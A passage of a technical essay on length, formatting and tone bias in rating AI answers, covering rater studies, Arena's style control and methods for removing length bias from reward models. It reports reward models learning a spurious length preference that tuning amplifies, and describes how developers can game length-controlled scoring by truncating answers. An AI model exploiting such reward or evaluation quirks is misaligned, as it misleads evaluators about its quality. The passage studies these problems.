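Asking raters to score correctness alone avoids the need to subtract the effect of length later, since they have no reason to reward it. The risk is that their opinion of other qualities, such as tone, still affects the correctness score. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with an accent and was warm in one interview but cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, though these were much the same in both. They generally denied that their liking for him had affected those ratings.

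Raters of AI answers can let their view of one quality affect their scores for another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, raters reported extra factual errors in answers that were merely off topic. Similarly, a rater impressed by a long answer could give it a higher score for correctness.

Wu and Aji tested separate scales in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the number of factual errors, the quality of the English and the length (about 50 or 100 words). Judges first compared answers on overall quality. Wu and Aji then collected separate comparisons for accuracy, helpfulness and language. The judges were GPT-4, crowdworkers and a team of 20 people with at least a master's degree.

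The most telling contest is between a short correct answer and a longer one with about three minor errors. The published scores imply these win rates for the correct answer:

| Judges | Overall question | Accuracy question |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 41% | 40% |
| Experts | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 72% |

The accuracy question greatly changed GPT-4's verdicts but had almost no effect on the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers apparently hadn't checked the facts, since they gave a short answer with major errors almost the same accuracy score as a short correct one (955 and 963 points, a difference of about one vote in a hundred). Rating accuracy separately doesn't help when raters don't know which answer is right.

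The comparison is also unfair to the human judges. GPT-4 judged each quality in a separate query, so its helpfulness verdict could not affect its accuracy verdict. The people rated all three qualities on one screen, where a halo effect would distort their ratings most. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would do if each rater judged only one quality. The expert figures are also rough, since the experts judged just 200 comparisons in the main part of the study.

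*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a commercial project that used separate scales, with more than 6,400 annotators and over 40,000 samples. Annotators scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, then ranked the pair. The verbosity score depended on what the prompt led the annotator to expect. For a yes-or-no question, a plain "yes" counted as succinct, and a "yes" with the question restated and an explanation added counted as verbose.

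Under the guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. Raters should mark an answer down for clarity if irrelevant details make it long, and for correctness if it is too short to include something important. This is more workable than "ignore length" because it tells raters how to score the problems that length can signal. Asking for the correctness score before the ranking may also help, as checking for errors first seemed to do in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

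The project had no comparison group working without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown. Of the annotators' written reasons for their rankings, 31.2% still included a length-related word such as "concise", "longer" or "detailed". Length may not have decided those rankings, because "detailed" can describe content and annotators may mention a feature that didn't sway them. The share was 38.0% in the coding tasks, where the guidelines told annotators to check that code had enough comments. The researchers think the guidelines caused the difference. If so, instructions can at least change what raters write about.

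The guidelines are less useful for length control because they tell annotators to slightly prefer the shorter of two answers they consider tied. Suppose two models are equally good, one always writes less, and a fifth of their pairs are tied. If the other pairs split evenly, the terser model wins 60% of all comparisons. The rule thus replaces a possible bias towards length with a definite bias against it. Recording a tie would avoid this.

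The verbosity scale also gives a high score to any answer that is long for its prompt, whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". An evaluator who used these scores to remove the effect of verbosity would also remove some of the effect of valuable detail. Separate scales for repetition and relevant detail would be more useful, and a program can measure length by counting words.

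The lawyers' rubric scores in *JudgmentBench* suggest that adding scales doesn't necessarily improve judgements. If evaluators want several scores, the safest design is to collect each from a different group of raters. This costs more, but raters who see only one scale can't carry over an impression from another.

### Telling raters who the answer is for

A rater who doesn't know what the user needs may judge an answer by how it looks. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether context reduces this. They took vague queries from public benchmarks, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and had language models write follow-up questions and answers. One pair might establish that the user has high blood pressure, while others specify the user's expertise or the length, format or level of detail they want.

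The researchers collected 2,700 ratings from people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. They compared three pairs of models in three settings, with 100 queries per setting and three raters per query. In the first setting, neither the models nor the raters saw any context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, both did. The table shows how often raters agreed with the majority verdict on their query, with the gain over the first setting in brackets.

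| Models compared | No context | Raters see context | Raters and models see context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% (+4.3) | 76.0% (+5.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% (+5.3) | 74.7% (+8.7) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% (+2.7) | 74.3% (+3.0) |

Malaviya and colleagues summarise the human gains as about 3 to 5 points. Five of the six figures fit that summary, and the sixth, 8.7, is the only statistically significant one. All six are positive, which suggests that context helps slightly.

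Agreement was also lower than these percentages suggest, because two out of three raters will often agree by luck. If three people choose at random between A, B and a tie, the average score on this measure is 63%, or 75% if they never choose a tie. So even with context, raters may not have agreed much more often than they would by chance.

We also can't credit the gains to context alone. Raters who saw the context had to check whether each answer met each of the user's requirements, about nine per query, before choosing a winner. Raters without context just chose a winner. The checklist could have raised agreement by making people read more carefully, or by giving them all the same things to count. To separate the effect of the context from that of the checklist, the study would need a group that saw the context without having to check anything.

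Context also changed the reasons raters gave. The share of justifications based on surface features, such as style, tone, length and conciseness, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The drop is weak evidence that these features had less influence on the votes. GPT-4o sorted the justifications, and the figure isn't reported separately for human and automated judges. Meeting the user's requirements counted as a content reason, so raters who had just checked a list of requirements would naturally mention requirements more often. People's explanations for their judgements can also be wrong, as the students in the warm and cold interviews showed.

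The votes give a more direct measure. Human raters' rankings changed only when the models, and not just the raters, had the context. Without context, the raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest tied. When only the raters saw the context, Gemini still led by 51% to 41%. When the models had it too, GPT-4o led by 53% to 33%. The ranking of Gemma and Jamba also reversed only in that setting.

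Context is still worth providing when an evaluator knows who the users are, because raters otherwise have to guess what would help those users. For length, the most useful context is how much the user wants to read, though the study had many requirements per query and didn't test this requirement separately.

### Confident tone: a warning or a way to check

An instruction to ignore how confident an answer sounds is even harder to follow than one to ignore length. Raters can see which answer is longer, but they can't tell which confident statement is false unless they know the facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI system's answers without sources or explanations agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. These numbers are extreme because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong,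 but they show that people can do worse than chance at spotting errors when a wrong answer seems plausible.

A typical warning is the disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which starts "Remember to verify this information". It doesn't include a way to verify the information, which sources or a search tool could provide.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested such tools on people who judged whether single sentences from an AI model were accurate. All of them could search the web, and some also saw the work of an AI assistant that had researched the sentence. The researchers varied how much of this work people saw, in ten groups of about 72 people each, and focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least sure of its verdict.

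Raters without the assistant were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw its search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023). No other display improved accuracy significantly. When the assistant also gave its verdict with its reasoning or its confidence, raters did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong.

This happened even though the interface warned people in several places that the assistant could be misleading. The warnings didn't prevent over-reliance. They may have reduced it, but we can't tell because Jain and colleagues had no group that saw the same display without the warnings. The warnings were also about the assistant, not the tone of the sentence under review, so this is only indirect evidence about confident answers.

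Practice seems to have helped more than the tool did. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and a display with the verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. The researchers didn't randomly assign raters to get more practice, and weaker raters may have dropped out, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

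The ten groups checked only about 14 sentences per hour on average, or more than four minutes per sentence. At that rate, checking a pair of answers with five factual claims each would take over 40 minutes, while lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically spent 1.9 minutes on a comparison. Evaluators could save time by having one group check the claims and showing the quotations it found to everyone who votes.

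Projects differ in which tools they allow. *HelpSteer3-Preference* encouraged annotators to search the web but banned language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process in which annotators could use both and language models checked some pairs in advance. Using language models is faster, but if the model makes a mistake, every annotator who relies on it may make the same one. The results from Jain and colleagues support showing annotators evidence without a verdict.

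Giving raters sources should reduce the influence of tone, because a rater who has read that a bridge opened in 1931 doesn't need to judge an answer about the date by how confident it sounds. Sources also help when hedging is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Raters can check whether the model hedged the claims that turned out to be wrong, whereas raters warned to disregard tone would have to ignore the hedging.

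A direct test could use word swaps like those of Park and colleagues to make confident and hedged versions of right and wrong answers. Raters would see a warning about tone, a set of quotations, both or neither. If the quotations work, raters who see them should no longer favor wrong answers for sounding confident or penalize right answers for hedging.

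## Adjusting the votes after they are collected

An evaluator who already has thousands of votes can estimate how much length and formatting helped the winning answers and subtract that from the scores, without changing the answers or the question. The usual method, style control, adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model.

### How style control works

An ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking comes from a logistic regression with one score for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to it. (LMSYS is the research group that started Chatbot Arena.) If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

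log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 when A and B are equally likely to win. Each *z* measures how much A's answer exceeds B's on one feature (length, headers, bold type or lists). Each *g* is a style coefficient that measures how much that difference affects the votes. The regression estimates the scores and the coefficients together. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores, which is equivalent to predicting the votes for two answers with the same length and formatting.

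An invented example shows how votes can separate the two. A meets B 1,000 times. In 800 comparisons A's answer is one unit longer, and A wins 60% of them. In the other 200 it is one unit shorter, and A wins half. The log-odds are 0.405 and 0, so

(a − b) + g = 0.405

(a − b) − g = 0

Both (a − b) and *g* come to about 0.20. A wins 58% of all the comparisons, but its predicted win rate at equal length is 55%. Without the 200 comparisons in which A wrote less, these votes would give only one equation, and the estimate of *g* would depend entirely on votes about other models.

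An extra 20 tokens matters more in a short answer than in a long one, so LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. With 40 tokens against 20 the result is 0.33, and with 520 against 500 it is 0.02. LMSYS then rescales this figure so that a coefficient gives the change in log-odds for a lead of one standard deviation. The coefficient for length was 0.249. Since e^0.249 is 1.28, a length lead of one standard deviation goes with 28% higher odds of winning, or a 56% win rate in an otherwise even contest.

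Now take a model that leads a rival by 0.20 in raw log-odds, which means that it wins 55% of their comparisons. Its answers are typically half a standard deviation longer. With a length coefficient of 0.238, the figure from Arena's 2025 analysis, the lead at equal length is

0.20 − 0.5 × 0.238 = 0.081

The expected win rate drops from 55% to 52%. On Arena's scale, the model's lead shrinks from 35 points to 14. This subtraction is an approximation, because a real fit re-estimates every score.

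Analysts often use a bootstrap to estimate how precise the scores are. They draw votes at random from the dataset until they have as many as they started with, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the model to this new set, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena replaced the bootstrap in July 2025 with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals and needs far less computing. Both methods measure only chance variation in the votes, not errors caused by a missing feature or a badly chosen formula. The intervals are also probably too narrow if the analyst treats ten votes by one person as ten separate opinions.

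### From an automated judge to Arena's voters

LMSYS built on length-controlled AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo and not a person compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's choices from three terms:

log-odds that the model beats the baseline = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The instruction term accounts for the baseline handling some of the 805 prompts better than others. The tanh function flattens large length differences. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a difference of two counts as 0.96, and anything beyond that adds almost nothing. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the prompts.

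The length adjustment was tested by asking models for concise or verbose answers. Before adjustment, the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose. The adjustment narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07).

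The target in that last result was a ranking of raw human votes, including any bias towards length, because Arena had no style control at the time. The improvement suggests that the automated judge relied on length more than people did, but it doesn't show that the same adjustment would make human votes more accurate.

LMSYS applied style control to human votes in August 2024. An expanded analysis in April 2025 added emojis and emotional tone. The table gives the coefficients from both.

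| Feature | Length and markdown (2024) | Markdown only (2024) | With emojis and tone (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Length mattered far more than anything else. When LMSYS added length to the model, the coefficient for lists fell by almost three-quarters, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

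Controlling for all four features changed the ranking considerably. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The ranking also depended on which features were controlled. Claude 3 Opus would have ranked 14th if only length were controlled and 8th if only markdown were.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers had a small advantage (0.029) and neutral ones a small disadvantage (−0.026). Emojis made almost no difference after adjusting for tone (−0.004). The effect of tone looks larger in the unadjusted win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but those rates don't account for which model wrote each answer. However,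 very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it holds back.

Tone here means warmth. The five categories don't record how confident an answer sounds, so a confident falsehood and a careful hedge can both count as neutral. So neither of these analyses holds confident tone fixed.

Arena still uses style control in 2026, but not everywhere. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code. In August 2025, Arena made the version without style control the default for its search ranking, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it used the same regression to correct two biases unrelated to style. Arena had started turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons,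 and voters in those comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

All this evidence is observational. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024, when it said it looked forward to randomised trials of length and markdown. Arena's changelog, which runs from July 2025 to late October 2026, lists no such trial.

### Clinicians, and the time an answer takes to load

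Two smaller projects have applied style control to different groups of voters. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and compared answers from two unnamed models. The winning answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others, but length had no significant effect in the regression.

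| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Wu, Wu and colleagues conclude that length contributes little to how clinicians judge quality, but their 1,571 votes are too few to support that. They scaled length much as LMSYS did, and their interval includes both zero and LMSYS's estimate of 0.249, so the clinicians may have cared about length as much as Arena's voters do.

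The opposite signs for bold type and lists are also hard to trust. Chatbots often put bold labels on list items, so the two features tend to appear together, and the regression estimates their separate effects from the minority of pairs in which they don't. An answer that leads by one standard deviation on both gains only 0.23, which is more believable than either coefficient alone.

The clinicians' ranking barely changed after adjustment, and the scores with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96. But GPT-4o overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at the top of the published score table, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points while staying in second-last place. A 50-point gain raises a model's win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 57%, so one model's score can change considerably even when the overall correlation is high.

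The other project, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), also adjusts for factors outside the text. Its chat application occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. The regression includes the differences in tokens, markdown elements and loading time between the two answers, plus a term for which model the user was already talking to.

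Users favoured longer answers, richer formatting and slower loading. The operators of compar:IA had suspected the opposite about speed, that fast models would seem more fluent. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of deeper thought.

Some models reason at length before they answer, which takes time and may improve the answer. Scale AI found that versions of Claude with this "extended thinking" beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though not on easier ones. Controlling only for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th. That drop may partly reflect the removal of a bias and partly a penalty for the reasoning that made its answers better. Randomly delaying the same answer for some users would separate the two effects.

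With Scale AI's full set of controls, that model fell less, to 3rd. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th, as it did with the control for length alone. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the platform.

### A closer look at the French votes

The most thorough analysis of this kind is *What Wins a Vote?*, which uses 137,293 votes from compar:IA. The researchers kept only French conversations in which the voter chose a winner. Because 11.2% of these continued after the vote, the researchers rebuilt each answer as it stood when the person voted, to avoid counting bold type the voter had never seen.

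They first fitted a model with five formatting features, using 137,113 votes on 116 AI models. They then fitted a joint model that added length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety, using the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. The figures below are changes in the odds of winning per standard deviation of a feature.

| Feature | Fitted alone | All five formatting features | Joint model |
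|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Bold type is clearly associated with winning in every model, but the strength of the association depends on what else the model includes. The estimated increase in the odds of winning falls from 19.0% in the formatting model to 11.0% in the joint model. The joint model uses fewer votes, but that does not explain the drop, because the formatting model gives 20.4% on those same votes. The joint estimate would raise an even chance of winning to 52.6%.

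Vocabulary variety, which Arena's published controls leave out, has the largest positive association in the joint model. The researchers measured it as the share of different words within a moving 50-word window, which is almost unrelated to total length. The same share taken over the whole answer has a larger, negative association (−26.3%), but that share falls automatically as an answer gets longer. Readers might like varied vocabulary as style. It might also come from technical terms in an answer that covers more material, in which case adjusting for it would remove differences in substance.

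The French study's estimate of the effect of length can't be compared with Arena's, which looks larger, because the French study uses the plain difference in tokens without dividing it by the two answers' total. The plain difference seems to be the worse choice. When the researchers split the votes by answer length, a one-standard-deviation lead in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among the shorter answers but only 6.3% among the longer ones. A single coefficient for plain differences will therefore correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

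Controlling for formatting alone left the ranking mostly intact, with a correlation of 0.985 between raw and adjusted scores. Some models still moved many places, with Mistral Large falling from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rising from 45th to 27th. Under the joint model, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks. GPT-5.3 gained 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, whose responses are heavily formatted, lost 48.

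Formatting was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. In the joint model, a lead of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the person voted after one exchange, and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. The researchers tentatively suggest that visual cues matter less once a voter has seen how each model handles follow-up questions. But voters chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different tasks or habits.

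How the researchers measured bold type could also be part of the reason. They counted it over the whole conversation, and a lead of ten bold phrases is more noticeable in one short answer than spread across five. But length also adds up over a conversation, and its association fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, so dilution is probably not the full explanation.

### Do adjusted rankings track ability better?

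If formatting wins votes that the content doesn't deserve, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to those from tests of ability without voting. *What Wins a Vote?* tested this with seven benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that compar:IA and the benchmark put the models in the same order.

| Benchmark (models in both) | Raw votes | Formatting control | Change (95% interval) | Joint control |
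|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite (38) | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions (32) | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) | 0.664 |
| LiveBench, mixed tasks (17) | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics (13) | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 |
| SciCode, scientific programming (12) | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) | 0.336 |
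| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (10) | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot, code editing (10) | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) | 0.539 |

Formatting control slightly lowered the agreement on all seven benchmarks. Every interval includes zero, though the one for FrontierMath barely does. Together, the seven results are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the same models appear in several rows.

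The test is still informative for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has the largest overlap. The interval there makes it unlikely that formatting control raised the correlation by more than about 0.05, so any improvement in how closely the rankings match general ability is probably small for these 38 models. The benchmarks are little help in judging the adjustment for the models that moved most on compar:IA's public site, such as GPT-5.3, because the index didn't include them.

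Capability benchmarks like these are also an imperfect check, because they reward correct answers to hard problems, while many people on a voting site want advice or help with a letter. An adjustment could make a ranking fairer on those tasks without bringing it closer to a mathematics score. When the researchers compared compar:IA with Arena's human rankings instead, formatting control raised the agreement slightly in all four comparisons, but again every interval included zero.

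### What the regression gets wrong

Style control removes the whole association between length and winning, although LMSYS acknowledges that some of it may reflect better answers. The model scores account for one AI model being better than another on average, but not for the same model's answers being longer when they contain more useful content. The votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of the association reflects better content. If half of the 0.238 in the earlier example did, the right adjustment would leave a lead of 0.14 and a win rate of 53.5%, not 52%.

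A single coefficient also hides differences between tasks. In the French data, code blocks had no detectable effect overall, but they were associated with 13.1% higher odds for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing requests. The estimate for bold type was positive in eight of nine kinds of task and negative for translation, where the interval included zero. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the prompts with unvalidated keyword rules. But they fit Arena's experience with search, and they suggest estimating separate coefficients for each task when there are enough votes.

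Analysts can control for an attribute only after somebody has noticed it. In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental was among the models that fell when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for tone and emojis along with length and markdown. Arena described the model, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), as a version that Meta had customised "to optimize for human preference". A developer who tunes a model to win votes will find whatever voters like, including attributes that no analyst has put in the regression.

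Developers can also exploit the length control itself. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The full-length answers nearly always won and the shortened ones nearly always lost. The regression therefore attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. The win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the data strongly support a large one. This reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate.

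The attack works because AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. Arena uses the same coefficients for all models, so one developer has little power to shift them. But a developer could still exploit a common coefficient by shortening answers on prompts where voters don't care about length. The model would lose no votes and still get a bonus for brevity. With a coefficient of 0.238, that bonus is about 41 points for a model that writes one standard deviation less than its rivals.

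### Publishing both rankings

The compar:IA researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This is good advice because the two measure different things, and a model that ranks about the same in both is a safer choice than one that drops twenty places after the adjustment. Arena already publishes both versions for four of its rankings.

A site that publishes rankings with and without adjustment should also publish its list of features, how it scales them and the coefficients, because "adjusted" can mean very different things. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on compar:IA's public site without style control and 1st with it. The research analysis, which used an earlier set of votes, ranked it 27th with a control for formatting alone. The people running a site should settle these choices before they see the resulting ranking, or they will be tempted to keep the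 version that looks most plausible. The default setting also matters because many visitors will never change it. Style control is on by default at compar:IA.

The true win rate can be higher or lower than both the raw and adjusted rates. In the earlier example, the raw win rate was 55% and the adjusted rate was 52%. If a confident tone that nobody measured also added 0.10 to the model's lead, its true win rate would be just under 50%.

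A randomised test of padding would be more useful than a third ranking, because it would show how much of the coefficient to subtract. If padding by one standard deviation raises a win rate from 50% to 56%, about 1,000 votes each on the short and padded versions would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Arena had collected more than five million votes by February 2026.

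## Removing the bias when a reward model is trained

Developers who train AI systems on human votes can also try to keep the raters' preference for longer answers out of the reward model, either by changing how the model learns from the votes or by correcting its scores afterwards. Bias matters more here than in a ranking, because training on a slightly biased reward model can produce a strongly biased system.

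### From a small preference to much longer answers

For each comparison, a reward model fitted to votes minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss depends on which answer won and not on why, so any feature that is common among winners helps to reduce it. If the winner is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can get 80% of them right just by counting tokens, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM*. In their own training data the winner was longer about 60% of the time.

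Reward models also easily learn to prefer longer answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won and only 57% on pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the latter pairs then rose slowly with more training data.

The developer next tunes a language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. A number β sets the strength of that penalty. The ideal result is

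new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a long answer and an equally good short one, and raters choose the long one 66% of the time. The reward model learns to score the long answer 0.66 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 66/34. The tuned model then writes the long answer 66% of the time with β = 1, 79% with β = 0.5, and 99.9% with β = 0.1.

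Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reported this kind of amplification in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In HH-RLHF, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet a model trained on these votes wrote answers about twice as long. Smaller values of β produced longer answers, as the formula predicts.

### Splitting the reward

A simple way to describe the problem is to write the reward as quality plus a nuisance term:

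r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g × L(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, q is its quality, L is its length and g is the amount each extra token adds to the reward model's score. The methods differ in what they do to the second term.

| Method | What happens to g × L | Must someone name the attribute first? |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | The developer subtracts a fixed amount per token | Yes |
| Separate length head | The model learns it as a separate score, which the developer discards | Yes |
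| Small biased expert | A second, smaller model absorbs it, and the developer discards that model | No, but the small model has to learn the right thing |
| Reshuffled pairs | Extra training pairs give the model no reason to reward length | No |
| Causal rubrics | Extra pairs do the same, and others strengthen q | No, but a language model has to name the aspects of quality |

Votes alone can't always separate quality from bias in a reward model's score. Liu and colleagues prove this for the extreme case of missing overlap, where quality and the nuisance attribute are perfectly correlated. Each method therefore has to add either new data or an assumption about which part of the score is bias.

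### A price per token

The length penalty makes the simplest assumption, that every token costs the same. Park and colleagues built it into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on votes without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability as its score:

s(y) = β × log(new probability / old probability)

Their version adds a length term to the usual loss:

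loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) + α × (L(chosen) − L(rejected)))

The α term accounts for the part of the vote that length might explain, so the language model has to learn only the rest. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than its rival starts with a lead of 1 point, and the vote has a weight of 0.27 in the first training step instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73, so the vote pushes the model 2.7 times as hard as a vote for the longer answer.

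The penalty kept answers close to their original length. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them about as highly as the answers from ordinary DPO. When Park and colleagues compared training runs with the same average answer length, the penalised models had win rates up to nearly 20% higher. The models were small, with 2.8 billion parameters, and no people judged the answers.

A fixed penalty per token penalizes useful words as much as padding. Suppose the warning about blood thinners in the ibuprofen answer is worth 0.6 points and takes 40 tokens. With α = 0.01, the value Park and colleagues used for dialogue, the penalty is 0.4 points, so including the warning still raises the score. With α = 0.05, their value for summaries, the penalty is 2 points and the model learns to leave the warning out.

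A later paper, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), instead changes how DPO calculates an answer's probability, to separate a preference for verbosity from the information in the answer. It reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

### Learning length separately and throwing it away

*ODIN* (2024) lets the reward model learn what length is worth. The model has two "heads", final layers that each turn its internal representation of an answer into a score. One produces the quality score q and the other a length score h. During training, their sum has to predict the votes:

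ranking loss = −log σ(q(chosen) + h(chosen) − q(rejected) − h(rejected))

A second loss ties length to the second head, where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers:

length loss = |ρ(q, L)| − ρ(h, L)

This loss is lowest when q is uncorrelated with length and h is perfectly correlated with it. A third loss, |W_q · W_h|, pushes the weights of the two heads towards perpendicular, so that the heads depend on different features of the answer. The total loss is the ranking loss plus the other two, each multiplied by a constant that the developers set to 1. They then discard h and train the language model on q alone.

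ODIN reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to about 0.01 on human rankings from OpenAssistant, where the chosen answer was longer in 66% of test pairs. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%.

| Pairs in the test set | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Chosen answer shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN still got fewer than half of the second group right, so removing the correlation did not make it neutral between long and short answers. Longer answers in this dataset may have been better on average, and the quality head may have learned that. Another possible reason is that the correlation pools answers to different prompts. A model can give long essays and short factual answers similar scores overall and still score the longer of two answers to the same question higher.

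ODIN also includes one of the few human tests in this literature. Eight college students compared answers from models trained with ODIN and models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The developers sensibly chose models whose answers had similar average lengths, and the students preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths tested. But each comparison used only 60 prompts, and the instructions listed brevity as a criterion.

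*Loose lips sink ships* describes a way to do this without measuring length. It trains a large reward model, the main expert, together with a much smaller one, and multiplies their outputs:

combined score ∝ main expert's score × biased expert's score

The two experts' combined score has to predict the votes. The small expert has 560 million parameters against the main expert's 7 billion, learns at a faster rate, and receives text with random noise added. These differences make it hard for the small expert to learn anything subtle, so it should pick up crude patterns such as length. The main expert then gains little from learning those patterns too, and the developers use only the main expert to train the language model.

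The method only partly separated reward from length. For three base models, the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.39 to 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.24, and from 0.18 to 0.14. The effect on the trained system was clearer. In one setup, its answers had an average length of 586, compared with 689 under an ordinary reward model and 513 before this training.

Human annotators gave the corrected system a win rate of 57.5% against the ordinary one, counting ties as half. The result is more convincing because the corrected system's answers were shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers would have lowered its win rate. Its win rate against the system from before reinforcement learning was only 54.2%, and the paper notes that its human evaluation used a limited number of samples.

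### Moving answers to the wrong question

Length, bold type and stock openings look the same whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues use this to build training pairs without listing the attributes they want to remove. They shuffle the dataset so that each prompt also gets answers written for other prompts, then label the new pairs by rule:

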